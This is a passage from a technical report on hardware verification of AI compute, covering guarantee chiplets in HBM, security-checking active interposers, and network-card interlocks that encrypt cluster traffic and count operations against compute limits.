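Each chiplet can add up the terms for the entries in its own stack, and the eight partial sums add up to (Br)ᵢ. The chiplets then do the same for A(Br) and Cr. For n = 4,096, each chiplet sends a few times 4,096 numbers, while each matrix has almost 17 million entries. Exact recalculation can't reduce the data sent in this way, because one chiplet would need all the original inputs for the operation it checks.

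The messages could travel through the compute die, encrypted and signed. A hostile die could then delay or drop them but not forge them, and the chiplets would not certify a job whose messages went missing. Separate wires in the interposer would be safer but would require changing the package. Nobody has published a design for either approach.

The chiplets also have to identify which piece of which array they are observing. In current HBM systems, the memory controller on the compute die translates each address into a channel, bank, row and column, and only these physical coordinates reach the stack (Yogananda and Li, 2026, *Beyond Host-Side Control*). The prover or the GPU's manufacturer would therefore have to disclose the translation. Rechecking should soon expose a false translation, because the results would not match.

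### Keeping the sample secret

As with any random check, the chiplet must choose its sample only after the results are in memory. It must also reread the inputs without the die detecting the read.

A guarantee chiplet would have difficulty reading today's HBM without the compute die detecting it. The controller on the compute die issues every command to the memory and must always track the state of each bank, so the chiplet's own reads would collide with these commands. One of the arrangements that Yogananda and Li study gives the base die control over refresh, the regular rewriting that keeps memory cells from losing their data. It needs a signal that shows the compute die which banks are busy. Using the same signal for sampling reads would reveal them to the compute die.

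Extra reads are harder to detect if the base die takes over the scheduling completely. The compute die then sends only read and write requests, and the base die decides when to carry them out. Extra reads would show up as slight delays among many others. An attacker might still find a pattern in the delays, but a constant stream of dummy reads could mask it. For random checks of network traffic, Petrie and Aarne similarly recommend running the cryptographic circuits all the time so that their activity does not reveal which packets they are authenticating.

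Snapshots need protection from a die that can rewrite memory during hashing. At 3 TB per second, an H100 can overwrite its entire memory in 27 milliseconds. If hashing takes longer than that and the die detects when hashing starts, it can replace whatever the chiplet has not yet hashed, unless the chiplet blocks writes or preserves the old contents.

### Heat, area and delay in an HBM4 stack

Until recently, the base die had little room for additional logic. Manufacturers of HBM4, the newest generation, can make the base die with the kind of process used for processors. One recent 12-layer stack has a base die made in a 4-nanometre process.

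Yogananda and Li calculated what happens when designers move parts of the memory controller into this die. A controller there sits in the same place as a guarantee chiplet, handles the same traffic and needs similar resources. Their figures come from simulations and circuit designs scaled to a 14-nanometre process, not from a built chip. The table covers a 16-layer stack.

| Functions on the base die | Area added | Change in base die power | Peak memory temperature | Added delay |
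|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (current arrangement) | 0 | 0 | 85.0 °C | 0 |
| Refresh and other maintenance | 0.24 mm² | 0.12 W | 85.3 °C | 0 |
| Maintenance and scheduling | 5.85 mm² | 1.77 W | 89.1 °C | 20–23 ns |
| Complete controller | 7.06 mm² | 1.94 W | 89.5 °C | 20–23 ns |

Most of the extra power in the last two rows goes to a new, narrower link to the compute die; the controller's logic and memory draw only 0.49 W. With a link that uses half as much energy per bit, the stack would run at 82.8 °C, cooler than it does now. Moving the complete controller and the old interface off the compute die also frees almost 17 mm² there per stack.

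In the model, each additional watt in the base die warms the hottest memory layer by 2.33 °C, and the operating limit is 95 °C. A Blackwell GPU draws about 1,000 W, so a checker drawing 1/192 of that would use roughly 5 W. Placing the whole checker under one stack would add roughly 12 °C and exceed the limit. Dividing it among eight stacks would add about 0.65 W and 1.5 °C to each, which stays within the limit even beside a complete controller.

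The area estimate supports the same conclusion. A Blackwell GPU has roughly 1,600 mm² of silicon, and 1/192 of that is about 8 mm², or 1 mm² per stack. An older manufacturing process would make both figures several times larger, and the memory controller takes up part of the margin. The checker would be unable to hash all memory traffic continuously, since that could take about 20 times its computing power.

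A chiplet that only monitors the traffic need not delay it, but one that all the traffic passes through would add time to every access. In the simulations, a link with a one-way delay of 10 nanoseconds kept almost full bandwidth. At 40 nanoseconds, continuous reading fell to between 84% and 93% of its former speed. Heat, area and delay therefore seem to be smaller obstacles than the gaps in what the chiplet can monitor, provided that it stays small and the work is divided among the stacks.

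### One standard, several custom base dies

Petrie's second advantage depends on HBM being the same everywhere, and there is good reason to think it is. The industry body JEDEC publishes the standard, all leading accelerators use HBM, and Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* counts it among the most successful and widely adopted examples of combining chiplets in one package. Petrie and Aarne add that HBM is difficult to manufacture, which makes it hard for a prover to find an unknown supplier of stacks that lack the chiplet.

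HBM4 makes the chiplet more practical but weakens this uniformity. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that OpenAI, NVIDIA and AMD are working with custom HBM, in which the base die can be made to the customer's design. Some custom designs replace the standard interface of 2,048 data wires with a narrow link that differs between customers. A chiplet between the base die and the interposer would have to be adapted to each link.

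The connection between the base die and the memory layers above it is the same in all four of Yogananda and Li's arrangements, so a guarantee circuit that monitored this connection could be the same for many accelerators. However, the circuit would have to be part of the base die, and if the accelerator's manufacturer commissions that die, the verifier again relies on the company it doubts. Even if the circuit's design is open, it receives only the signals that the closed die around it delivers. A separate chiplet would be more independent of the manufacturer but less uniform across accelerators.

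The core of either design could build on existing work. Petrie and colleagues propose developing an open-source guarantee processor as a separate chip or as a block within a larger one, possibly by extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for roots of trust. Memory manufacturers also have commercial reasons to put processors into HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to do so because some calculations run more efficiently when the data stays in the stack. But manufacturers cannot add a chiplet or a base die to a finished package, so the accelerators now in data centres would remain without a guarantee processor of this kind.

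### Attested programs in memory modules

Processors inside memory already exist in another form. UPMEM's memory modules contain small 350 MHz processors beside ordinary DDR4 memory, and each processor has 64 MB to itself. *Memclave* (Choudhari, van Rissenbeck and Rossow, 2026) ran attested programs on these processors, using a server that contained 2,560 of them.

The modules have no root of trust, no cryptographic circuits and no protection from the host, which can load any program into them or read their working memory. Memclave adds security through software alone:

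1. When the server starts, its trusted platform module (TPM) records a measurement of a small hypervisor. This program runs beneath the operating system and takes away the operating system's access to the modules' control registers.
2. The hypervisor places a loader in each memory-side processor. The loader generates a secret key and keeps it in the registers of one dedicated thread, which the user's programs cannot read.
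3. A remote user checks the signed measurements and agrees on a session key with the loader.
4. The loader accepts only programs that carry a valid authentication code under this key. Before running them, it scans them for instructions that could replace the loader or expose its key.

The trusted code is small, with about 900 lines for the memory-side processor and 1,100 for the part of the hypervisor that guards the control registers. All 16 programs in a standard benchmark suite ran on the system after modest changes. This is good evidence that a small, auditable program at the memory can control what runs there and prove it to a remote party.

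Cryptographic operations were slow without dedicated circuits. Loading a program took 108 milliseconds with authentication and 8 without. Agreeing on a session key took 13.6 seconds, because the processors cannot multiply 32-bit numbers in a single instruction. Transfers within a module ran at 15 MB per second when encrypted and 141 MB per second when unencrypted. Even with all the processors working in parallel, encrypting the modules' full memory would take about four seconds. A guarantee chiplet without hashing hardware would be just as slow, and far too slow to catch a die that can rewrite its memory in milliseconds.

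Programs that compute a lot for each load slowed down less. For a simple neural network with layers 1,024 values wide, Memclave was about eight times slower than the unprotected modules. It was 1.5 times slower at a width of 4,096 and 6% slower at 16,384.

But Memclave protects a program that runs in the memory, while Petrie's chiplet would watch a program that runs elsewhere. UPMEM's hardware gives only one processor at a time access to the memory, either the host or the memory-side processor, and switching between them takes 4 to 7 milliseconds. The chiplet would have to read the memory while the accelerator is using it at full speed, and no experiment has tested that.

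Its trust assumptions are also the opposite. Choudhari and colleagues assume that the memory hardware is genuine and behaves as specified, and they exclude attackers who probe the memory bus. Their root of trust is the host's TPM, which has weaknesses against a physical attacker. They argue that the method would also work on Samsung's HBM with built-in processors, which has similar control and data interfaces, but they did not try it. To make the memory the root of trust, a verifier would need to add what UPMEM's modules lack, above all a key of their own.

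### A sealed position and its maker

Wires inside the package are much harder to reach than those on a circuit board. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes HBM's connections as sealed in with the processor, which makes reading or altering the signals extremely difficult even for someone who holds the device, as long as the accelerator also isolates the memory properly. BOLT's secure database relies on this assumption, which the paper does not test by attacking a package. Gu and colleagues similarly think that opening an H100 to probe the memory wires would probably destroy it. The kind of bus probe that defeated Intel's and AMD's processors would be of little use here.

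The same position makes the chiplet harder to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of a guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors can scan chiplets before assembly, but once a memory stack covers the chiplet, they can hardly examine it without taking the accelerator apart. Someone could swap the scanned chiplets for altered ones on the way to the packaging plant, so the parties would have to guard that route or destroy a sample of finished accelerators to inspect their chiplets. The fine structures of an advanced manufacturing process also make any scan harder, which favors building the chiplet in an older process if heat limits allow.

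Petrie and Aarne offer two other ways to trust the maker less. One is to put the logic on a field-programmable gate array. Its regular structure is easier to inspect, and the parties can vary its configuration to make a backdoor prepared in advance useless. Such chips need considerably more area and power for the same work, and both are scarce under a stack of memory.

The other is to use three processors from different manufacturers and take the majority result. Each stack would need its own three, because the eight chiplets under the eight stacks each see a different eighth of the data and so cannot check one another. More suppliers also mean more chances that one of them plants a way to sabotage the accelerator, as Petrie and Aarne themselves point out.

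Rival states may not accept any of this. The paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines a system in which both sides need to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect.

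## A package interposer that polices untrusted chiplets

An active interposer contains logic as well as the wires that connect a package's dies, so it could check the dies' messages and block any that break a rule. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) proposes such an interposer for packages in which all the other dies may be malicious. "2.5D" refers to mounting chiplets side by side on an interposer.

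Trusted factories rarely offer the newest manufacturing processes, so a government agency that needs fast chips usually has to buy them from factories it cannot trust. Under this proposal, the agency would buy chiplets on the open market, and trusted facilities would make only the interposer and assemble the package. An older process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, is enough for the interposer. The French research institute CEA-Leti and STMicroelectronics have built a 96-core processor on a 65-nanometre active interposer, though not for security. The evidence for the security design comes from simulations and computer-generated layouts of ordinary multi-core processors.

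Without checks, a malicious chiplet could read data meant for another chiplet, impersonate it, or alter and divert its messages. The threat may come from a hidden circuit (a hardware Trojan), a design error or malicious software. The interposer's wiring prevents much of this because each chiplet connects only to its own interface and never receives messages addressed to others. Rules about memory access prevent the rest.

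### A memory request through the transaction monitor

Nabeel and colleagues simulated 64 small ARM cores on four chiplets, which share four memory chiplets. In the interposer, a transaction monitor guards each memory chiplet. A write request passes through it as follows:

1. The core sends the request to its interface in the interposer. The interface adds the core's identity number, which is part of the interposer's wiring, so the chiplet cannot change it.
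2. The bus carries the request to the monitor in front of the right memory chiplet.
3. The monitor looks for an address rule that allows the request. Each rule names a core, a memory region and a permission (read, write or both). It defines the region by an address A and a mask M: the region runs from A AND NOT M to A OR M, which takes only simple bit operations to compute.
4. The monitor then checks the data rules. Each one forbids a core to write a particular value, such as a secret key, to a particular region.
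5. If an address rule allows the request and no data rule forbids it, a filter passes it to the memory. Otherwise the filter drops it, the core receives an error message, and a small trusted processor in the interposer receives an alert.

The monitor also denies any request that matches no rule. Refusals take as long as approvals and always produce the same error message, so an attacker cannot use them to learn which addresses are in use. In one simulation, a core tried to overwrite another core's result. The monitor blocked the request, and the stored result did not change.

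The data rules are weaker than the address rules because they compare each write with a list of 32-bit values. A malicious core could scramble a key before writing it, and the rule would no longer match. Each monitor also held only 16 rules of each kind, and each doubling of that number roughly doubled most of the hardware overheads.

### A coherence message through the checker

Most modern processors keep copies of recently used data in caches on their own chiplets. A coherence protocol keeps these copies consistent. Before a core changes a value, for example, other caches receive messages that make them discard their copies. The hardware sends these messages automatically, and the protocol does not check whether a chiplet has permission to use the memory.

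Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*, point out that a malicious chiplet can change data in memory that it does not own and has never accessed, even if it does not sit between the victim and the memory. Transaction monitors would miss this attack because they do not examine coherence messages.

Messages that follow the protocol can also leak information, because the protocol announces some writes to every chiplet. In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021) simulated a spy program on one chiplet that used these announcements to signal to a malicious circuit on another. The program sent 128 bits, the length of a common encryption key, in 29 microseconds.

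Their remedy is to put coherence message checkers into the interposer. The simulated system has eight chiplets with eight RISC-V cores each (RISC-V is an open processor design) and 4 GB of memory, divided into 64 regions. Suppose a core needs to change a value that is not in its cache:

1. Its chiplet sends a request for exclusive access to the interposer.
2. A checker at the chiplet's link reads the message's type, sender, destination and address. It confirms that the sender is one of that chiplet's eight cores and looks up the region in a table, which gives each chiplet no access, read-only access or full access.
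3. If any check fails, the whole system stops. Otherwise the request continues to the memory controller, which may tell all cores to discard their copies.
4. A second checker, at the memory controller, keeps this announcement from chiplets that have no access to the region. It tells the requesting core on their behalf that they hold no copy. The answer is safe because they could never have loaded the data.

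The table stores two bits for each combination of chiplet and region, so it takes 64 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 bits. The twelve copies in the interposer take only 1.5 KB in total.

Stopping the system protects the data, but it also lets any malicious chiplet shut down the machine with one forbidden message. Chacon and colleagues considered isolating only the offending chiplet, but avoiding deadlocks would then require major changes to the coherence protocol. The checkers also do not protect cores on the same chiplet from one another.

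In tests, the researchers injected forged messages, and the checkers stopped the system before any forged message entered the interposer's network. With the checkers on, the malicious circuit no longer received any of the spy program's signals.

### Slowdown, area and power

*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, reports an average slowdown of about 4%, which shrinks as systems grow. The 2021 version tested part of SPEC 2006, a standard collection of general-purpose programs, with an interposer that ran at 250 MHz, a quarter of the chiplets' speed. Some programs hardly slowed down, but one slowed by about 27% because it often needed data that was not in its cache. When two programs ran together, they ran between 5% slower and 6% faster than without the checkers. The second checker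 can speed up the system because it removes unnecessary announcements from the network.

The average is a poor guide to AI workloads. Generating text for a few users requires constantly reading from memory, so it is closer to the worst case than to a typical program. But GPUs tolerate memory delays better than ordinary processors because they can switch between many threads while they wait.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a review with the same title as the original proposal, adds that the secured system uses 18.5% less silicon and 3.2% less power. Both figures come from *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which compared an active interposer with security logic to a passive one without it. That layout had 64 RISC-V cores and monitors with address and data rules but no coherence checkers, so no single version of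 the design has produced all three figures.

| Comparison | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer area, secured active against unsecured passive | −18.5% | Network and voltage regulators moved into the interposer |
| Interposer power, secured active against unsecured passive | −3.2% | More efficient wiring, mostly offset by the security logic |
| Active interposer's power, with security against without | +151% | Security logic |
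| Whole system's power, with security against without | +1.17% | Security logic |
| Average speed on SPEC 2006, with coherence checkers | about −4% | Security logic |

The savings come from the active interposer, and the security logic reduces them. Park and colleagues moved the communication network and the voltage regulators from separate chiplets into the interposer, which left fewer chiplets on top and let the interposer shrink. The active interposer can also amplify signals along the way, which avoids the power wasted by long wires without amplifiers. Without security logic, the active interposer would have drawn 66.7 milliwatts, 61% less than the passive interposer's 172.8. The security logic raised this to 167.2 milliwatts, using up almost the whole power saving.

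The 3.2% reduction covers only the interposer, although Williams and colleagues describe it as a reduction in total system power. The current drawn by the chiplets and interposer together fell by about 0.8%.

Nabeel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because both of their systems had active interposers and differed only in the security logic. That logic added 13% to the system's power consumption and 9% to the area of its logic circuits. The chips did not get larger, because the chiplets on top determine the interposer's size. These percentages were higher than in Park and colleagues' system, partly because the ARM cores that Nabeel and colleagues used are very small.

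### Central and distributed roots of trust

Most proposals for packages with many chiplets put the root of trust on a dedicated chiplet. Williams and colleagues object that an untrusted factory could compromise this chiplet as easily as any other. Even an uncompromised one receives only the messages that the network delivers to it, so it could miss a malicious chiplet's actions, and the network itself could be malicious.

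The first objection is weaker, because a trusted factory could also make the security chiplet. Nabeel and colleagues reply that the builder would then need trusted manufacturing for both the chiplet and the interposer. The security chiplet would also become a bottleneck if every message had to pass through it.

The chip industry's alternative is to put a full root of trust on a main security chiplet and a smaller root on every other chiplet. *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, a Semiconductor Engineering article by Rambus, which sells both kinds of root, describes this design. Each small root stores an identity key, checks its chiplet's firmware at start-up and helps encrypt messages to other chiplets. It also sends measurements to the main chiplet, which decides whether to accept the smaller root's chiplet and provides attestation for the whole package.

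A small root of trust in each chiplet can reveal a swapped chiplet or altered firmware, which the interposer's rules cannot. Encryption also reduces the need to trust the network. But each root shares a die with the circuits it measures. A manufacturer can hide a malicious circuit in a chiplet without changing the root, which will still produce correct measurements. The interposer would still limit what that circuit could reach.

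A package could therefore use both, with a central root for attestation and an active interposer for access control. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) provides some support for this division. It simulated security checks that delayed a processor by two or eight clock cycles, and concluded that frequent checks should stay on the processor's chip while rare ones could move to a separate chiplet. Attestation is rare, but access checks accompany every message, and an interposer is a good place for them because the messages pass through it anyway.

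### Fabricked and AMD's chiplet interconnect

AMD already builds its server processors from chiplets, joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Their root of trust is a small security processor that sets up protection for confidential virtual machines and runs only firmware signed by AMD.

*FABRICKED*, a 2026 paper by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, showed that misconfiguring the interconnect can defeat this root of trust. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, which AMD's threat model assumes an attacker may have. It needs no physical access, whereas TEE.fail required a bus probe to forge evidence from a server processor. On a Zen 5 processor, some of the security processor's writes never reached memory, yet the setup appeared to succeed. The researchers could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.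 AMD acknowledged the vulnerability after they reported it in August 2025.

Fabricked is strong evidence that a root of trust on one part of a chip depends on the interconnect around it. The security processor ran genuine firmware but still certified a false state because the interconnect misdirected its writes.

It also exposes a risk in the interposer design, since an attacker who can change the interposer's rules does not have to break the hardware that enforces them. AMD's interconnect failed without a malicious circuit because untrusted software could change its settings. An active interposer from a trusted factory also has settings, namely its tables of rules. Chacon and colleagues assign these tables to a secure operating system on the interposer, but they did not build that operating system. Nabeel and colleagues assume that nobody misuses the interface for loading programs and data.

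### HBM links that run directly between dies

The interposer can police only the traffic that passes through its checkers. In Park and colleagues' layout, each group of cores reaches its second-level cache through direct wires between two chiplets. These wires run through the interposer but bypass the monitored network, which carries only a fraction of the system's traffic. AI accelerators connect the compute die to HBM in a similar way, so an interposer that checked only a shared network would miss most of an accelerator's data.

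Checking the HBM links would require far more capacity. Each 64-bit link in the simulated interposer carries 2 GB per second at 250 MHz. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its HBM, which would take about 1,500 such links to carry.

Enforcing address rules requires checking only the requests, which makes the task more manageable. If each request moves 64 bytes, an H100 makes about 47 billion requests per second. About 190 checkers could keep up if each handled one request per clock cycle. There might be room for them, since logic fills only 2.7% of Park and colleagues' interposer. Park and colleagues kept that share low because more logic means more manufacturing defects, and they expect few additional defects if the share stays below about 5%.

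The checks would take two clock cycles (8 nanoseconds), less than the 10-nanosecond link delay that barely reduced HBM bandwidth in Yogananda and Li's simulations. But if a checker delayed or dropped a command without signaling this to the memory controller on the compute die, the controller's record of the memory's state would become incorrect. The accelerator's manufacturer would therefore have to change the controller.

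Even with enough checkers, address rules would block little on these links, because an accelerator's compute die is normally allowed to use all of its HBM. The rules cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one if both use the same memory. A guarantee chiplet under the HBM would examine the data rather than the addresses.

Chacon and colleagues write that their design could include GPUs and other accelerators as long as they take part in the coherence protocol. Access rules make more sense where chiplets have different rights. For instance, if a package has a separate chiplet for external connections, the interposer could stop that chiplet from reading the memory regions that hold a model's weights. However, the compute die must be able to send results out of the package, so a malicious compute die could copy the weights into a region that the external-connection chiplet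 is allowed to read.

The business case also depends on a market that barely exists for AI accelerators. Williams and colleagues observe that one company designs nearly all the chiplets in a current package and another manufactures them. An accelerator designer would have to let a third party make the interposer and build its own logic into it.

### Access control without attestation

The interposer enforces access rules but does not attest to anything. None of the designs includes a signing key or a report that a remote verifier could check, so the verifier could not tell a machine with strict rules from one that allows everything. When a monitor blocks a request, the alert goes to a trusted processor in the interposer or to a trusted computer connected to it. Williams and colleagues leave secure boot to future work.

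The interposer design is adequate for its intended user, such as an agency that distrusts its suppliers but operates the machine itself. Nabeel and colleagues assume a trusted operating environment and exclude physical attacks by the end user. In an international agreement, the end user is the prover, who would control the computer that loads the programs and could attack the package in private. Semiconductor Engineering's *probing attacks against chiplets* summarises an experiment in which the circuits that drive an interposer's wires were easier to probe with a laser than a chip's internal circuits.

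To support attestation, the interposer's trusted processor would need a certified key. It would have to measure its own software and the rule tables, then sign the measurements together with the verifier's nonce. Because the rules can change at any time, it would also need to record every change since start-up. The verifier would then know which chiplets could reach which parts of memory, but not what they computed.

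## A gatekeeper on the network path

An active interposer has to be built into the accelerator's package from the start. A gatekeeper placed where data enter and leave the machine could be added to existing servers. It could also observe how the accelerators in a cluster work together, which a component inside a single package cannot.

In the strongest version of flexHEG that Petrie and Aarne propose, all of an accelerator's data, instructions and results would pass through an interlock. A guarantee processor would read traffic from the interlock's buffer and control the encryption keys for the links to other accelerators. Without the right key, two accelerators cannot exchange readable data, so the interlock can block a connection as well as report it.

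Because the interlock treats the accelerator as a black box, engineers could adapt it to a new chip quickly and with little help from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne consider four positions for it: on the accelerator die, in a chiplet beside it, in the HBM, or in a separate device that relays network traffic. The closer it is to the die, the less delay it may add. In a simpler version, the interlock only reads the buffer and leaves the encryption to other hardware.

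### The network card as an interlock

The network card is the easiest place to retrofit an interlock. It already carries the traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster, and modern cards such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data-centre operators can also replace the card, as Amazon does when it puts its own cards into NVIDIA's NVL72 systems.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take two to four person-years to find out whether existing cards could serve as guarantee processors, and another 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor for future cards. The largest cloud companies already have their own hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting their networks, and replacing these would be costly.

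Moving the interlock from the accelerator to the network card enlarges the black box to include the host processor, its memory, any local drives and usually several accelerators. Data can also leave the server by other routes. In a GB200 system, one network connects the accelerators, a second leads to storage and the internet, and a third serves the management controller. A gatekeeper on the first network leaves the other two unguarded. Each server tray also holds up to eight drives, and someone could fill them with data and carry them away. The verifier would therefore have to guard all the networks and put the server in a secure enclosure.

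### Amazon's Nitro as a precedent

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already uses cards on the network path as a security boundary. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that all networking and storage traffic passes through Nitro Cards, which are physically separate from the main board where customers' programs run. One of these cards, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. A server starts as follows:

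1. A security chip on the main board holds the main processors in reset, so they cannot run any code.
2. The Nitro Controller starts from its own read-only code and checks its firmware. If the firmware has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server goes out of service.
3. The controller checks the main board's firmware, including that of the management controller.
4. Only then does the security chip release the main processors.

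So an external root of trust checks the host before the host can do anything. While the server is running, the encryption keys for networking and storage exist in plaintext only inside the cards. Recent cards also encrypt traffic between customers' virtual machines, and AWS says this does not slow the traffic. But a small hypervisor on the main processors assigns each GPU to a virtual machine, so the cards do not control the GPUs directly.

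*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites a 2023 review by an outside security company, NCC Group, that affirmed Amazon's security claims about Nitro. In 2026, Amazon also added a formally verified component with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof covers the isolation of virtual machines from one another, but not control over what leaves a server.

Nitro is good evidence that a separate card can carry all of a server's traffic and enforce rules on it at the scale of a large cloud. Amazon designs the cards, signs their firmware and runs the data centres, so Nitro provides no evidence that a government could use such a card to check on the cloud company. The system protects customers from Amazon's staff and from each other, but customers still have to trust Amazon as a company.

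### Forming an encrypted cluster

A single interlock can do little more than log one machine's traffic. For claims about a whole cluster, the interlocks have to recognise one another and keep outsiders out. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure:

1. The operator declares a graph that shows which devices may send data to which others. Each device has a unique identity.
2. The guarantee processor at each device reads the graph and lists the devices it will send data to.
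3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which can approve the connections and limit their bandwidth or duration. In the other, it looks the keys up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends it to them.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender has approval.
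7. The receivers load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and the job can start.

Public-key cryptography is slow, but the devices need it only to exchange session keys. All later traffic uses a much faster cipher.

The choice in the third step matters most to a verifier. If an outside authority hands out the keys, it learns about every cluster before the job starts and can refuse one that is too large. With local tables, nobody outside has to know about the cluster, so the guarantee processors must enforce any limit themselves. The tables also become part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who can add a key can admit a fake device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party overseeing the devices' manufacture publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them.

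Some switches add up data from many accelerators as it passes through them, which reduces network traffic during training. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so each of these switches would also need a guarantee processor and keys.

### One compromised node

In this procedure, each sender uses one session key for all its receivers. That suits AI training, where an accelerator often sends the same data to many others and can encrypt it once. But an attacker who extracts the keys from one node can read everything transmitted by the senders that share keys with it, including data meant for other nodes, and can forge messages from those senders. In a cluster where every node sends to every other, a single compromised node exposes all the traffic.

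Separate keys for each pair of nodes would limit the damage to the compromised node's own connections. But a cluster of 100,000 nodes that all communicate would then need about ten billion keys instead of 100,000, and each sender would have to encrypt the same data separately for every receiver.

Petrie and Aarne instead propose that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent, using a private key that never leaves the device. Receivers would then discover forged messages, but only after a delay. The signatures would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

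They also do not stop the compromised node from decrypting data and sending it to accelerators outside the approved cluster. A limit on cluster size therefore depends on every node in the cluster. The outside accelerators could do a useful share of the work only if the compromised node's connection were fast enough, so a prover who wanted to double the size of a large cluster would probably have to compromise many nodes.

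### The cost of encrypting each link

The usual cipher for such links is AES-GCM, which encrypts data and adds an authentication code that reveals any alteration. It generates a stream of random-looking bytes from the key and a counter, then combines each data byte with a byte from the stream. The circuits can prepare the stream before the data arrive, so encryption adds almost no delay. The sender must never use the same counter value twice with one key, because an attacker could then work out the secret used to compute the authentication codes.

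Petrie and Aarne derive their figure of 75 operations per byte from the structure of the cipher. With a 256-bit key, AES runs 14 rounds of about four operations on each byte, or roughly 50 operations, and authentication takes about half as many again. If a link carries B bytes per second and the accelerator performs C operations per second, encrypting the link takes a share of

75 × B / C

of the accelerator's computing power. For an H100, C is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

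| Link | B | Calculation | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 75 × 3 × 10¹² / 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 75 × 9 × 10¹¹ / 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 75 × 1.28 × 10¹¹ / 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth, which would give 11% again. Using the 128 GB/s they state elsewhere for PCIe gives their result of 0.5%.

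The percentages are the circuitry and power that encryption would need, relative to the accelerator's own. The accelerator would not slow down by that much, since dedicated circuits would do the work. Encryption at the network card needs little enough circuitry and power that commercial cards already encrypt all their traffic.

### Authenticating a random share of the traffic

An interlock on a faster link may not have the capacity to encrypt everything. For this case, Petrie and Aarne describe a cheaper scheme that authenticates only some blocks of data:

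1. When two devices connect, one privately sends the other a key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks carry a genuine authentication code, on average about one in N. All the others carry a fake code that looks the same.
3. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine codes.

An attacker on the wire cannot tell which blocks have genuine codes. The receiver leaves some of the genuine codes unchecked, partly to save work and partly because an attacker might otherwise use a spare device to test which blocks are safe to alter. To hinder such tests further, a device that finds a false code should react after an irregular delay.

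If the receiver checks a share c of all blocks, an attacker who alters m blocks scattered through the traffic escapes detection with probability (1 − c)ᵐ.

| Share of blocks checked | 1 altered block | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The scheme can detect a prover who replaces a large part of the traffic, but it usually misses one who needs to change very little. If the receiver checks one block in 1,000, a prover who alters 50 blocks escapes detection 95% of the time. With blocks of 4 KB, that is 200 KB of false data, enough for a program or a list of instructions. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating important blocks, such as those that contain records of the computation.

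Authenticating one block in 100 reduces the computation needed for NVLink from about 3% to 0.03% of an H100's computing power. But the data then travel unencrypted, so the interlock loses much of its ability to block unapproved machines. It can still reject data they send, but it cannot prevent them from reading data on the wire.

### Counting operations across a cluster

With authenticated links, interlocks could enforce a limit on the total computation behind a model, which no single accelerator can measure. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

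1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number and starts a count of its accelerator's operations at zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a table with the counts of all accelerators that may have influenced those data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own table. If it already has an entry, it keeps the higher count.

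The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With only a running total, B would return a count of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time to get 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

For a million accelerators, the table takes about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant because accelerators typically exchange gigabytes at a time. But 30 MB would be a burden for jobs that exchange many small messages, so those would need a more compact record.

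A developer might try to reset the count by ending a run just below the limit and feeding its weights into a new run as "training data". The interlock would therefore hash all data from outside the cluster, so that an auditor could later confirm where the data came from, or at least that it had existed for some minimum time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a minimum age of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs and would have to wait more than two years in total between them.

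The method departs from the black-box principle in one respect, because the interlock needs a count of the operations its own accelerator performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, program code or power readings. A compromised accelerator could falsify the counters. A more cautious verifier could assume that the accelerator ran at peak speed whenever it was switched on. This requires knowing only the chip's true peak speed, but it counts idle time as computation at full speed.

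*flexHEG*, a talk by Davidad on the same proposal, describes an alternative to attaching records to the data. The developer declares the whole computation in advance, the secure processors check that it is permitted, and each then confirms that its own accelerator carries out the declared part. This would catch a forbidden job before it starts. However, a fixed declaration cannot fully describe a mixture-of-experts model, because the model chooses which experts to use as it runs.

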